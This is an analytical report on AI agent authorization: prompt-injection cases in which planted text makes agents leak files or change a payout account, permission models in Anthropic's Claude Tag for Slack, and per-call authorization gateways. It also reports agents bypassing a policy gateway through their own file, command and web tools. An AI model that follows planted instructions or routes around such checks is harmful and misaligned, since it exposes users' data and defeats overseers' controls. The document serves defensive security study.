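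David C warns against filters that block known attack phrases, since an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. Zenity's account of the Copilot Studio fix illustrates the problem. David C also fears a repeat of the history of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, after many websites had adopted SQL without protection. Better defaults came after about a decade of breaches. Companies are now adding language models to their software in much the same way, without an equivalent of the parameterised query.

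### Why a low success rate is not a guarantee

PromptArmor's attack on Copilot Cowork succeeded in all five trials while Cowork was choosing automatically between two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. This shows that the success was not a rare accident, but five trials are few, and an attack that works only 55% of the time would succeed in all five about once in twenty. PromptArmor then selected Opus 4.7, the more advanced model, and the same text worked again. Opus leaked more files because it searched more thoroughly for recent documents. A more capable model can therefore do more damage when an attack succeeds, even though it may resist more attacks.

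The result applies to one carefully prepared attack, and other models may well resist it. Yet even a very low average rate would not settle the matter. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 1%, an attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 99% chance in 500. Sending the same email to 500 employees takes almost no effort, but each copy counts as an attempt only if the recipient's agent reads it.

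Real attempts are not independent, because a model that resists a particular text once may resist it every time. But attackers can change the text, as a researcher in *Agents of Chaos* did after each of Ash's refusals. A rate that a developer reports in a model's *system card*, the document that describes its testing, depends on the attacks tested, and a determined attacker can look for one that the developer did not include. A 1% failure rate is also more serious for attacks than for ordinary errors, because ordinary errors fall mostly on unimportant tasks, while an attacker chooses the target.

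David C expects that attackers will usually have to refine an attack before it works, so he advises companies to record and investigate failed tool calls. This is most useful when the attacker has to experiment on the company's own system. An attacker who can buy access to the same product can refine the attack elsewhere.

### Reducing an agent's rights as it reads

David C also mentions a design rule that emerged from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from somebody, its rights should drop to that person's. One way to write this for an agent that user *R* has started, and that has read text by authors *A*₁ to *A*ₙ, is

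Priv(*D*) = Priv(*R*) ∩ Priv(*A*₁) ∩ … ∩ Priv(*A*ₙ).

The agent may then do only what both the user and every author could do. In Costello's test, the agent would have lost the right to open the other ticket as soon as it read the low-rights user's description, so the attack would have failed even if the model had followed all the instructions in it.

EchoLeak is harder to stop this way, because Copilot retrieved the outsider's email and the confidential material together. Revoking Copilot's right to read files after that would not remove their contents from the model's context. The rule would also have to cover every way data can leave, including images that a browser loads automatically, and ReLeak suggests that finding them all is difficult.

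The rule would also block legitimate work. Employees often file a ticket because they need something done that they have no right to do themselves. An administrator's agent that dropped to the employee's rights on reading the ticket could not help with it. A single email from outside the company would restrict the agent even more, since a stranger has no rights in the company's systems and the intersection would be empty. Copilot could then summarise that email but could not compare it with an internal document.

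An administrator could restore some of these rights by approving particular actions. The system could also track which text influenced each action, as CaMeL does, so that reading an email does not restrict everything the agent does afterward. Either way, the system has to attribute text to the right person. In SearchLeak, the text arrived as if the victim had written it, and in the Cowork case, the user had personally uploaded the malicious skill.

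## Claude Tag: whose permissions apply in a shared channel

ServiceNow's agents and Microsoft 365 Copilot take their permissions from the one person using them. In a Slack channel, it is less obvious whose permissions should apply, because several people may direct an agent in the same thread and everyone reads its answer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, launched Claude Tag, its agent for Slack, on 23 June 2026. It chose to give Claude its own accounts in channels rather than have it use any member's permissions. Everyone who is allowed to give Claude a task can use those accounts through Claude.

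Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026), published a day after the launch, explains the reasons. The product is still in public beta, and Anthropic has already changed one important part of the original design.

### Accounts for the agent

With *agent identity*, the agent acts under its own accounts and permissions instead of a user's. An administrator sets up an account for Claude in each system it needs. Claude then posts in Slack as the Claude app, proposes code changes as the Claude GitHub App, and queries the company's data warehouse through a service account.

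Administrators collect credentials, code repositories and instructions in *bundles*. According to Anthropic's documentation, a bundle can apply to one channel, a workspace or all of Slack, and a channel gets everything from all three levels. An engineering channel might have access to the code and the data warehouse, while a general channel has access only to the warehouse. Public channels in a workspace share one identity. Each private channel has its own, and what Claude learns there is not shared with the rest of the workspace. In a one-to-one direct message, Claude instead uses the accounts that the person has connected.

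Claude's account in a tool determines what Claude can open there. Anthropic offers no setting for individual folders or projects, so an administrator who wants Claude to see only part of Google Drive has to share only that part with Claude's account. Administrators can also limit the addresses and types of request that a credential works for, which controls which functions Claude can call but not which records come back.

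### From a message to the warehouse

Suppose an intern tags Claude in a channel and asks for a chart of last week's sign-ups. According to Anthropic, such a request goes through these steps:

1. Claude opens a session in a thread under the intern's message.
2. The session runs in a sandbox created for that thread, which holds none of the administrator's credentials.
3. The model writes a query, and the sandbox sends it towards the warehouse. The query first reaches *Agent Proxy*, a program between the sandbox and everything outside it. Agent Proxy checks the destination against the administrator's rules and blocks any host that no rule allows.
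4. If the channel has a credential for that destination, Agent Proxy fetches it from a separate store and attaches it to the request. The model and the sandbox never receive it.
5. The warehouse checks that Claude's service account may run the query, and returns the result.
6. Claude posts the chart in the thread, where everyone in the channel can read it.

Keeping credentials away from the model prevents the kind of disclosure that Beede's testers obtained from another company's agent. Pluto Security, which tested Claude Tag, called this part of the design "genuinely strong" and confirmed that requests to unapproved destinations failed.

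Before the request reaches the data, Agent Proxy checks the destination and the warehouse checks the service account, but neither checks the intern's permissions. This is ambient authority, because the model only has to name a destination and the credential supplies the right to use it. When two bundles contain credentials for the same service, Agent Proxy uses the one from the narrower level, and Claude does not try the other if the service refuses the first. This avoids the mistake of trying each authority until one works, but the choice of credential still depends on the channel and not on the person making the request.

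Anthropic acknowledges that a member who has no access to a repository can ask Claude to read it, and Claude will do so if the channel's settings give Claude access. Anthropic calls this "unusual" but considers it necessary for agents that work with teams and on their own.

All four lines of Gallo's condition hold here. As with the helpdesk agent that unlocks accounts, whether Claude is a confused deputy depends on whether someone with the authority to approve this use of its access has done so.

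### Why Anthropic dropped "act as the user"

Anthropic first argues that agents increasingly work alone. It estimates that the length of task an agent can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months. Claude can schedule work for later or respond to an event long after the person who set it up has logged off, which an agent that needs a signed-in user cannot do.

The other argument is that several people steer Claude in a channel. Anthropic's example is three engineers and a product manager debugging together. If each of them adds to the task, no single person's permissions will always be the right ones.

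Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026), a later update, describes a harder case. Two engineers, Priya and Devon, are working on the same bug. Priya posts a theory and Devon posts some evidence, but neither writes to Claude or asks for anything. Claude reads the messages together, opens a thread and starts to investigate. If the requester is the person whose message caused the agent to act, this task has two requesters or none, and neither engineer knew they were making a request.

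Keycard sells software that ties an agent's actions to the person who asked, so it has a commercial reason to disagree with Anthropic. Yet Keycard also concludes that an agent serving a whole channel should usually have its own identity, and that any agent needs one for jobs with no person involved.

These are good reasons to give Claude its own accounts, but weaker reasons to ignore the requester's permissions when a specific person is asking. The intern who wanted a chart was a single, identified person waiting for an answer, so software could have checked the intern's permissions before running the query.

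Anthropic also argued in June that a shared channel could never become "a side door into someone's private documents", because no personal credentials were involved. That depends on which accounts the administrator connects. Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag's access model in Slack* (2026), published that July, reports that for services such as Google Drive, a bundle reused the login of the administrator who had connected it. Anthropic's current instructions tell administrators to create a dedicated account and not to connect a personal one. An administrator who connects a personal account anyway lets the whole channel use that login, much like the manager who shares an agent built on their own database account.

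### Channel membership as an access decision

Tenable, a security company that describes itself as a partner of Anthropic, warns that a company's Slack channels are now part of its access controls. Nothing checks what the person who tagged Claude is allowed to open in the connected service. Slack's own GitHub integration, by contrast, uses each person's GitHub login and shows only what that person can see.

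Tenable reported its concerns to Anthropic on 30 June. Anthropic replied the same day, explaining the access model, and two days later confirmed that it had passed Tenable's comments on the set-up process to its product team. In its published account, Tenable treats the behaviour as something to configure carefully and does not call it a vulnerability.

In *7 Claude Tag Security Risks*, Borah (2026) describes the arrangement as "authorization laundering" and a confused deputy problem. Borah works for Akto, which sells security software for agents, and wrote the article for the Cloud Security Alliance's website. In one example, a product manager has Claude reverse a software deployment that the manager could not have reversed directly. Borah points out that people join channels to follow a discussion, and that companies rarely track who can use an agent as membership changes.

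Anthropic does not dispute the facts. In its documentation, it warns that when a bundle applies to a public channel, "the channel's join policy becomes the effective access control", and advises administrators to keep powerful credentials in private channels. The disagreement is over whether leaving this to administrators is good enough.

Anthropic replies that administrators decide what Claude can access in each channel, and can match that access to the member with the fewest permissions. Doing so solves the problem, because Claude can then open only what every member of the channel can open. But someone has to adjust the access again when a less privileged person joins. In the same post, Anthropic also writes that the teams who benefit most give Claude generous access from the start and reduce it later, which conflicts with matching the least privileged member's permissions when a channel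 includes an intern.

By default, anyone in a channel with Claude can address it, but administrators on the Enterprise plan can also require users to have a role that includes Claude Tag. Claude then treats thread replies from people without that role as background and does not act on them. Anthropic acknowledges that companies cannot limit use to a list of people in one channel. The role requirement can stop an intern from using Claude in any channel, but it cannot let the intern use Claude while keeping them from reading a particular repository through it. To do that, a company has to control who is in the channel.

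An administrator could give Claude written instructions not to discuss the budget with interns, but Anthropic describes such instructions as guidance rather than an enforced limit. By default, members of the company's Claude organisation can also edit the instructions for channels they are in.

How far the administrator's decision counts as agreement depends on how it was made. If an administrator gives a private channel of eight engineers access to their own repository, it seems fair to say that the company has agreed to what those eight do with it. That is harder to say of a public channel that anyone may join later, and harder still when access spreads by default. The first credential an administrator adds for a service from the main connectors page works in every channel as soon as it is saved. A bundle can also apply to every channel whose name matches a pattern, so anyone who can rename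 a channel can bring it under the bundle. Administrators who use these settings approve access for channels, and people they never considered can then use that access.

Tenable recommends managing channel membership "as the IAM [identity and access management] boundary it is by default". This describes the situation in practice better than the same article's statement that an invitation to a channel gives the invited person no new permissions, which is true of the person's own accounts.

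Agent identity makes clear which actions the agent took, since connected systems record them under Claude's accounts, but finding out who requested them takes more work. Borah notes that Anthropic's log links each task to a requester, so an investigator has to match that log with the connected system's log.

### Personal connectors

At launch, Claude could not use a member's own accounts in a channel. *Claude Tag*, a page in a personal online wiki, reports that this changed on 24 September 2026. It explains that most companies gave channels few connections because they wanted access to depend on the person rather than the channel. Claude therefore could not reach much of what people needed, such as their calendars and private documents.

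The new feature is a form of *per-request authority binding*, which runs each action only with the authority of the person whose request caused it. In an example from the announcement, retold on the wiki page, Priya is in a channel connected to GitHub and asks Claude to compare a plan in her Google Drive with what the team has released. Claude reads the code changes through the channel's GitHub connection and the plan through Priya's own Drive connection.

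Anthropic describes how Claude gets permission to do this:

1. Claude shows Priya a prompt in the thread that nobody else can see. She can allow the use of her connectors, allow it with review, or refuse.
2. If she allows it, Claude works with her permissions in a session that only she can open. The actions go on record under her name.
3. With review, Claude shows her every result before posting it. Without review, Claude holds back only results that a check for sensitive content has flagged, and posts the rest directly.

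If Devon makes the same request, Claude can offer to use Devon's connectors but not Priya's. Other people's requests in Priya's thread run with the channel's access. Scheduled tasks and work Claude starts itself never use anyone's personal connectors.

Claude does not hold Priya's permissions while it works for Devon, so Devon cannot get into her accounts by asking Claude for them. Planted text is still a risk when Claude works for Priya, because Claude has to read the thread to do its job, and the thread may contain messages from people who want to see her files. Anthropic says these messages reach Claude as information about the task, not as instructions. It says another person's message "can't use your connectors", but only that Claude is "designed" not to let such a message redirect Priya's task. Software can enforce the rule about whose request may use a connector, but whether a message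 sways the model while it works for Priya depends at least partly on the model.

In Pluto Security's tests, Claude refused every planted instruction, including those in Slack messages, GitHub issues and repository documents. This is encouraging, but the tests covered only the attacks one company thought of.

Asking Priya also improves on the agents and apps that accepted approval from the wrong person. Keycard reports that at one of its own company meetings, an agent asked for approval to delete an entry in a task tracker, and a colleague clicked the button. Keycard's software checked whether he had the right to delete the entry, found that he did not, and blocked the deletion. The agent's framework would have accepted a click from anybody in the channel. Claude Tag avoids this for personal connectors by showing the prompt only to the requester.

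Priya can save her consent for future requests, and it then applies in every channel. If she saves a choice to skip review while in a private channel with two close colleagues, that choice also applies in a public channel with hundreds of readers.

The sensitive-content check does not make up for this. It screens for types of content, such as passwords, pay, health information and unannounced plans. Anthropic calls it "a screen, not a guarantee", and states that it does not check whether other people in the channel have the same access as the requester. It might block a salary figure in a channel where everybody works in payroll, but allow an ordinary-looking document that half the readers could not open themselves. Claude Opus 5 runs the checks on these tasks, and if a company has switched that model off, Claude declines any task that needs personal connectors.

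Enterprise administrators can require review of every result, but those on the Team plan cannot. Neither group can turn the feature off for the whole organisation. To keep a service out of channels, they have to restrict its connector.

The feature also leaves the channel's own access untouched. If Claude's account can open a document that Priya's cannot, Claude will still read it for her when she asks. Writing *C* for what Claude's accounts in the channel can open and *R* for the requester, Claude can now draw on

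*C* ∪ Priv(*R*),

which is everything that either of them may open. Personal connectors bind Priya's authority to Priya's requests, but they do not limit her requests to her authority.

### The finance chief's agent

All these rules concern what the agent may read, but an agent in a channel also shows other people what it has read. *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) illustrates the difference with a scenario from a white paper by the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for logging in to online services.

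A chief financial officer (CFO) puts an agent in a Slack channel, where it runs with the CFO's credentials. A junior analyst asks it about the quarter's compensation budget. The agent retrieves budget spreadsheets, compensation plans and senior executives' salaries, all of which the CFO is allowed to open. It answers in the channel, so the analyst and everyone else there learn what the chief executive earns.

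Kolhe's version contains two failures. The first is that the agent used the finance chief's authority on the analyst's behalf, which makes it a confused deputy. Running the request with the analyst's rights would have prevented this. The second failure can occur even when the finance chief asks the question. The finance chief is entitled to the answer and all the checks pass, but the analyst still sees the salaries. This is the *audience problem*, though in the OAuth standard "audience" means the service that a token is for.

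Claude Tag's original design largely avoided this scenario by keeping personal accounts out of channels. With personal connectors, a finance chief can cause it by asking a question and approving the result. The safeguard relies on the finance chief noticing who else is in the channel.

Kolhe, who works for the identity software company Okta, proposes to settle the matter before the agent reads anything. The system looks up the members *m*₁ to *m*ₙ of the channel, works out

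Priv(*m*₁) ∩ Priv(*m*₂) ∩ … ∩ Priv(*m*ₙ),

and gives the agent a credential that covers only this overlap. The agent cannot reveal the executives' salaries because it never fetches them. That is safer than searching a finished answer for secrets, as Harness-MU does.

Kolhe also claims that the same missing check caused four serious vulnerabilities of 2025, including EchoLeak and BodySnatcher. This claim is too broad. Looking up a channel's members would not have prevented EchoLeak, which sent data to an outsider's server, or BodySnatcher, which accepted an outsider as an administrator.

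The overlap is also difficult to compute. The company would have to match every reader, not just the requester, to an account in every connected system and keep accurate records of what each account may open. Tenable notes that new members can see a channel's earlier messages, so an answer that all its readers were allowed to see on Monday may be visible by Friday to someone who lacks permission.

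Keycard's post describes a simpler check, made just before the software replies in the channel. The software would fetch the current members, verify that each may see the data, and send the answer privately to the requester if any member may not. Keycard has not built a complete version, and the post's author reports seeing no vendor demonstrate one in a channel that people are joining and leaving.

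By default, Claude Tag does not let Claude answer in a channel that includes a Slack guest, such as a contractor with limited access. An administrator can change this, but Claude then will not search the rest of the workspace from that channel, because the results could include messages the guest cannot see. On a stricter setting, Claude also loses all connections that the channel inherits from the workspace. These rules are practical because they depend only on whether each reader is a guest. They do not distinguish between employees, so they treat an intern and a finance director alike as full members.

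### Three colleagues and five files

A small example shows how the possible rules differ. A channel has three members, and Claude has an account that can open some of the company's files:

| File | Director | Engineer | Intern | Claude's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch plan | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Source code | no | yes | no | yes |
| Project budget | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Salaries | yes | no | no | no |
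| Holiday rota | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each member asks once for each file, which makes 15 requests, and Claude posts every answer in the channel. In ten of the requests, the person asking has access to the file. The results under four rules are:

| Claude may post a file if access belongs to | Files posted | Requester had no access | At least one reader had no access | Refused although requester had access |
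|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's account | 9 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| The requester | 10 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Both of these | 6 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Every reader | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

If Claude acts with its own permissions, the intern can obtain the source code and the budget, and the director can obtain the source code. These are the three possible confused deputy cases. The engineer's own request for the source code also causes a leak, because the intern and the director can read the answer. Nobody can obtain the salaries through Claude, because its account cannot open them. The holiday rota is also unavailable, although sharing it would harm nobody, because no administrator thought to give Claude access.

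If Claude uses the requester's rights, all three confused deputy cases disappear and Claude refuses nobody who has access. But when the director asks for the salaries, Claude posts them where the engineer and the intern can see them. That is probably the worst leak in the example, and it could not have happened under the agent's rights. Using the requester's rights is therefore less safe in this respect, which supports Anthropic's original argument about the side door.

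Requiring both permissions keeps the salaries out of the channel and blocks the intern's requests for the source code and the budget. Three leaks remain, each caused by someone requesting a file they are allowed to open. The engineer can still expose the source code to the director and the intern, and either the engineer or the director can expose the budget to the intern.

Only the rule about every reader prevents all the leaks, but it does so by refusing the engineer the source code and the budget, which may be the files the engineer needs most. If a contractor with access to none of the files joined the channel, Claude could post nothing from them. Keycard's suggestion would help. If Claude read files with the requester's rights and sent the four withheld answers by direct message, all ten requests from people with access would succeed without a leak.

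An administrator can get the same six answers as the last rule by giving Claude's account access to only the launch plan and the rota. This is what it means to fit a channel to its least-privileged member. It needs no new software, but it works only until the channel's members or their rights change.

Claude Tag with personal connectors follows none of the four rules, because it can use Claude's access or the requester's. If the members approved every use of their connectors and every result, Claude would post 13 files. Three would go to a requester without access, and seven would reach at least one reader without access. Reviewing results could stop the director from posting the salaries, but it would not stop the intern from getting the budget, because Claude would read the budget through its own account and the review covers only work with personal connectors.

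### The promised overlay

In its June post, Anthropic announced plans for an "identity-aware overlay" for organisations with more complicated permissions. Claude would act only when both the channel's settings and "the requesting user's own permissions" allow it. This is the third rule in the example, and it would replace *C* ∪ Priv(*R*) with *C* ∩ Priv(*R*). Tenable says organisations will also be able to rely on the user's identity alone in a particular channel.

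The overlay does not appear to have shipped by early December 2026. Borah wrote in August that it was still only planned, and advised companies to set up Claude Tag as if it did not exist. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) contain no entry for it up to 12 November, but this is weak evidence because they also omit personal connectors in channels, which did ship. Anthropic's current documentation is stronger evidence, because it lists as an advantage of the design that what Claude can do in a channel "never changes based on who asked", which would be false with the overlay in place.

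Anthropic also promised a way for a user to approve a single sensitive action without permanently widening the agent's access. The prompt for personal connectors resembles this, but it lends Claude the requester's access and does not require approval for actions Claude can already take.

The overlay would resolve Borah's main objection, since the product manager could no longer use Claude to reverse a deployment. It would not solve the audience problem. It also works only if there is a requesting user, and Anthropic's description does not specify whose permissions would apply when Claude starts work from two people's messages, as it did with Priya and Devon.

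## ScopeGate: checking each tool call before it runs

Anthropic's promised overlay would make Claude's access depend on who is asking. To enforce such a rule, a company needs software that can stop an action after the model has chosen it but before it takes effect. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) presents ScopeGate, a small open-source program that can do this, and audits popular developer tools that do not do it by default.

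### Choosing tools and checking calls

The usual way to limit an agent is to choose its tools, which Mellafe Zuvic calls *capability gating*. An agent with no refund tool cannot issue refunds. But if a company relies on capability gating alone, an agent that can issue refunds can issue any refund to any account. The model fills in the call's arguments, such as the amount of a refund and the account it goes to. The software around the model often checks that these values have the right form, but a thief's account number has the same form as a customer's. *Per-call authorization* means checking a tool call, with its actual argument values, outside the model before the call runs.

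"Capability" in this phrase means that a tool is available to the agent, whereas Hardy's capability is an unforgeable reference to one particular resource. A refund tool is more like the license Tymshare gave its compiler, because the model names an account in text and the tool supplies the authority to pay it. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) uses the word in a third sense, to mean a type of action combined with a test of its arguments, such as permission to write files inside one folder.

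### The audit of three toolkits

Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code of two frameworks for building agents, LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, and of the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. The audit looked for a check that compares the actual values in a tool call with a policy before the call takes effect, and refuses the call unless the policy allows it. None of them had such a check by default.

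| Software | What it checks by default | What it takes from the model |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | The tool exists, and the values usually have the right form | Any well-formed values |
| LlamaIndex | The tool exists | The values for the tool |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | The developer has enabled the action, and the Stripe key permits it | Amount, customer and redirect address, among others |

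LangChain lets developers attach code that observes each call, but the code's return value does not stop the call. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* describes a component that developers can add to pause certain calls until a person has reviewed them. With Stripe, developers can use a restricted key, whose permissions determine which tools are available, according to Stripe. The key can prevent an agent from issuing any refunds, but it cannot distinguish a correct refund from a fraudulent one.

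Mellafe Zuvic did not test any live service and does not claim to have found vulnerabilities in these products. The audit describes documented design choices that leave authorization to the developer, which is defensible because the makers of a general framework cannot know which accounts a company trusts. An agent is exposed only if its developer gives it tools with real effects and relies on the defaults. The audit covers only particular versions of the code and excludes the server that Stripe hosts for agents, whose code is not public.

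The same gap exists in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. According to Microsoft's *Securing MCP*, the protocol has no built-in step that checks a call against a policy before the call runs. Microsoft has released an open-source toolkit to add one.

### A payout, step by step

Suppose a shop's agent can change the bank account that receives the shop's earnings. The agent reads an email containing planted text, and the model proposes changing the account to a stranger's. ScopeGate receives the name of the tool and the values, then applies its checks in this order:

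1. *Scope.* ScopeGate looks for the tool in the company's policy and refuses any tool that is not there. The policy includes the payout tool, so the call continues.
2. *Permitted values.* The policy can give a list of permitted values for each argument. Here, the list of accounts contains only the shop's own. The stranger's account is not on it, so ScopeGate refuses the call and the tool never runs.
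3. *Money ceiling.* If a call moves money, the amount must be an ordinary number between zero and a set limit. This would apply to a refund.
4. *Idempotency.* Some actions need an idempotency key, a label that lets a payment system recognise a repeated request and avoid paying twice. ScopeGate refuses these actions if the key is missing.
5. *Default deny.* ScopeGate allows only calls that have passed every check that applies to them. If an error occurs along the way, it refuses the call.

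Mellafe Zuvic ran this example in LangChain with a simulated shop. Without ScopeGate, LangChain changed the account, but the same call failed at the second step when ScopeGate was in place.

In the published procedure, ScopeGate's idempotency check confirms only that a key is present, so the payment system still has to detect repeated calls.

### Why the model must not write the policy

The second step works because the planted email can change the account the model proposes but not the list ScopeGate checks it against. If the model wrote the list, the email could change that too.

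Mellafe Zuvic therefore requires that no part of the policy come from a model's output, directly or indirectly, and that the policy stay fixed throughout a conversation. These requirements apply even to policies that a company prepares in advance. Otherwise, an attacker could plant a bad account in the list and have the agent use it later.

Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, takes a looser approach in a product that also checks tool calls outside the agent. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) explains that staff can write rules in ordinary language and the product converts them into Cedar, a policy language. If a model does the conversion, the product violates Mellafe Zuvic's requirement. That requirement seems stricter than necessary here, provided a person who understands Cedar reads the finished rule and no outside text reaches the model that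 writes it.

### How often models try, and what ScopeGate stopped

A check on tool calls matters more if models often propose bad ones. Mellafe Zuvic measured how often they do by giving 27 models planted text that presented an unauthorized action as a necessary part of the user's task. A model's response counted as an attempt if it proposed the action or produced equivalent evidence of following the planted text. The average attempt rate was 0.603 for 12 cheaper models and 0.189 for 15 flagship models. The test environment prevented real harm, so these are not rates of successful attacks.

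Rates varied widely between models. GPT-4o-mini attempted the action every time and Gemini 3.1 Pro never did, but some flagship models also had high rates. Mellafe Zuvic gives no confidence interval for the difference between the groups. The grouping is based on price and suitability for heavy use, not on knowledge of which models companies deploy.

In a separate comparison, the wording of the planted text changed how often GLM-4.7 attempted the action, from 28% of trials when the text made a crude demand to 100% when it tied the action to the user's task. A company that tests its agent only with crude demands could therefore badly underestimate the risk. The comparison used one author's collection of attacks and only single-turn conversations.

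In its own tests, ScopeGate allowed none of 48 prepared calls designed to get around it with altered spellings, unusual data types or extreme amounts. In another test, the model GLM-5.2 played an attacker for 40 rounds and learned why ScopeGate had refused each attempt. ScopeGate refused all 29 of its unauthorized attempts. The other 11 rounds produced nine malformed outputs and two harmless calls, which ScopeGate allowed.

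These results mostly show that the code works as intended. Whether an account is on a list has a definite answer, so a correct program leaves an attacker little room for persuasion. Tests like these are useful for finding programming errors, and they found one in an early version of ScopeGate, which checked only whether an amount was too large and so let through the special value "not a number". Mellafe Zuvic fixed this, but cautions that other attackers or longer tests might find more errors.

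ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate calls in a test of ordinary use. Ten calls are too few to show how often it would interrupt real work. That depends mainly on how complete a company's lists are.

### The right action for the wrong person

Mellafe Zuvic's definition of per-call authorization includes the principal for whom a call runs. The published procedure, however, takes only the idempotency key from the information about the session. For each constrained argument *k* of a tool *t*, ScopeGate tests whether

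*value* ∈ *A*(*t*, *k*),

where *A* is the list of permitted values. The list is the same whoever made the request.

This is enough for the payout example, because nobody should send the shop's earnings to a stranger. It is not enough for the employee who asks for everyone's salaries. The policy has to permit queries to the salary table for the personnel department, so the employee's identical query passes every check. Removing the table from the list would stop the employee, but it would stop the personnel department too. A shared workspace needs a list that also depends on the requester *u*:

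*value* ∈ *A*(*t*, *k*, *u*).

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) presents a gateway of the same name that checks both the requester and the values before a tool call runs. To test how much the requester check matters, Kodathala reconstructed nine situations from *Agents of Chaos* and compared the complete gateway with a version that checked only values. The complete gateway blocked the harmful calls in all nine, while the values-only version blocked them in four. In the other five, someone other than the owner used a tool that the owner legitimately needed, so a rule that ignored the requester had to allow both people or neither. Kodathala wrote both versions and chose the rules, so the comparison shows which cases each kind of check can distinguish, not how competing products perform.

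Kodathala tested a safety classifier as a content filter. It flagged only four of eight attack scenarios because the other four looked like ordinary requests.

### What adding the requester would take

The requester's identity has to come from a source other than the model. If the model fills in a "requested by" field along with the other values, planted text can change that field too, or the model can get it wrong. *μ-Bench* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests voice agents that serve several people at once, using tools that trust the agent to identify the requester. Such an agent can reach the right result through a call it attributed to the wrong person, so *μ-Bench* also uses a stricter measure of success that allows no unauthorized or misattributed calls.

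In aiAuthZ, each user's software signs every message with that user's secret key. The gateway verifies the signature, rejects old or repeated messages, and records who sent the latest valid one. Each tool call must then include that message's identifier, and the gateway applies the sender's permissions, so a false claim of ownership in the message text has no effect.

This design would need changes to work in a Slack thread. aiAuthZ ties each session to the first user who sends a valid message and rejects messages from anyone else, so a thread with several participants would need a separate session for each. Slack users also do not sign their messages with personal keys, so the host program would have to rely on Slack's record of who sent each message. As Keycard pointed out, it would also have to match that person to an account in every connected system.

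The identity must then stay attached to the call until the check. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) describes MCP servers that keep one authorized connection and use it for every later call, regardless of who caused it. *AGENTCAP* (2026) proposes a safer design in which a policy engine issues a narrow permission for an approved call, tied to one agent and one session. That permission would still be too broad for a thread where several people share a session.

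Finally, the policy needs rules about which users may do what. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the example of a rule that lets only a user named John process refunds, and only up to $500. The rule takes John's identity from a login token and the amount from the tool call. The example also shows how easily a rule can differ from what its author meant. The stated limit is "$500 or less", but the rule requires an amount below 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500.

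Naming every person in every rule is impractical for a large company, and checking an existing permission may be enough. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (Kumar, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) describes a gateway in daily use that connects a company's staff to dozens of tool servers. When a tool runs under a service account, the gateway attaches the account's credential only after checking that the person may act through that account. Kumar and colleagues describe skipping this check as a confused deputy problem "in disguise".

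That would stop an employee who has no right to use the personnel department's service account. But once the gateway has approved someone, the connected system checks only the service account's permissions. If the account can read both the holiday rota and the salary table, anyone with permission to use it for the rota can also read the salaries. To prevent this, the company would need separate accounts or a further check on the values.

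All of these checks also depend on the agent having no other way to act. In Kodathala's tests with two agent programs, the model sometimes bypassed the gateway by using the programs' own tools for files, commands and web access. Keeping credentials on the gateway gives stronger protection, because tools that bypass the gateway can't use them.

### Where fixed lists run out

Lists suit values that a company knows in advance, such as its own bank accounts, but are less suitable for anything new. Kodathala tried a list of known payees on simulated banking tasks from AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for planted instructions. The gateway blocked all seven calls that would have served the attacker, but it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. The agents' completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 100% to 80%. Both models had resisted the attacks without the gateway, so in this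 test the gateway made the agents less useful without reducing the number of successful attacks.

Writing messages is even harder to restrict. A company can list the channels where an agent may post, but not every sentence it may write there. An attack can also use a permitted recipient, as the Copilot Cowork leak did with a message to the user's own Teams account, which almost any list would allow. In the Now Assist attack, the agent copied one support ticket into another. New tickets arrive constantly, so a fixed list of ticket numbers would soon be out of date, and a rule letting the administrator's agent read and edit any ticket would have allowed the attack.

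*ToolFence* (2026) addresses this by having a second model compare each call's values with the user's authenticated request. The second model can accept a new payee whom the user named, without anyone updating a list. But this again leaves the final decision to a model, which ScopeGate was meant to avoid.

### Deriving permissions from the task

Another approach is to work out what each task needs. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, do this with the OAuth scopes that services such as Gmail and Slack already define. The agent submits a plan, and MiniScope calculates the smallest set of scopes that covers it. In symbols, it minimises

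Σᵥ cost(*v*) · *x*ᵥ,

where *x*ᵥ is 1 if the set includes scope *v* and 0 otherwise, and the cost is the number of operations that the scope permits. Every call in the plan must fall under at least one chosen scope. MiniScope then asks the user to approve any new permissions, checks each call against them, and keeps the user's real credentials away from the agent.

In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations fall under more than one branch of the permission structure, so choosing the narrowest scope for each operation separately may not give the smallest total. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether the best answer is unique. Two sets of scopes can have the same total but expose different data, and the calculation alone is no basis for choosing between them.

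MiniScope also revealed excess permissions in existing products. ChatGPT's Gmail connection offered only reading but requested scopes covering 50 operations, including changing and deleting emails, when scopes covering 32 would have been enough. In tests with simulated requests, MiniScope's calculations and checks added 1% to 6% to the agent's running time.

Unlike ScopeGate, MiniScope does not check values. Permission to send Slack messages usually covers every recipient in the workspace, so planted text could still redirect a message. Zhu and colleagues could have limited the permission to the recipient in the plan, but chose not to because frequent detailed prompts might lead people to approve everything. That concern seems reasonable, because *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor whose users approved 93% of their coding agent's permission prompts.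 Most of those requests may have been legitimate, however.

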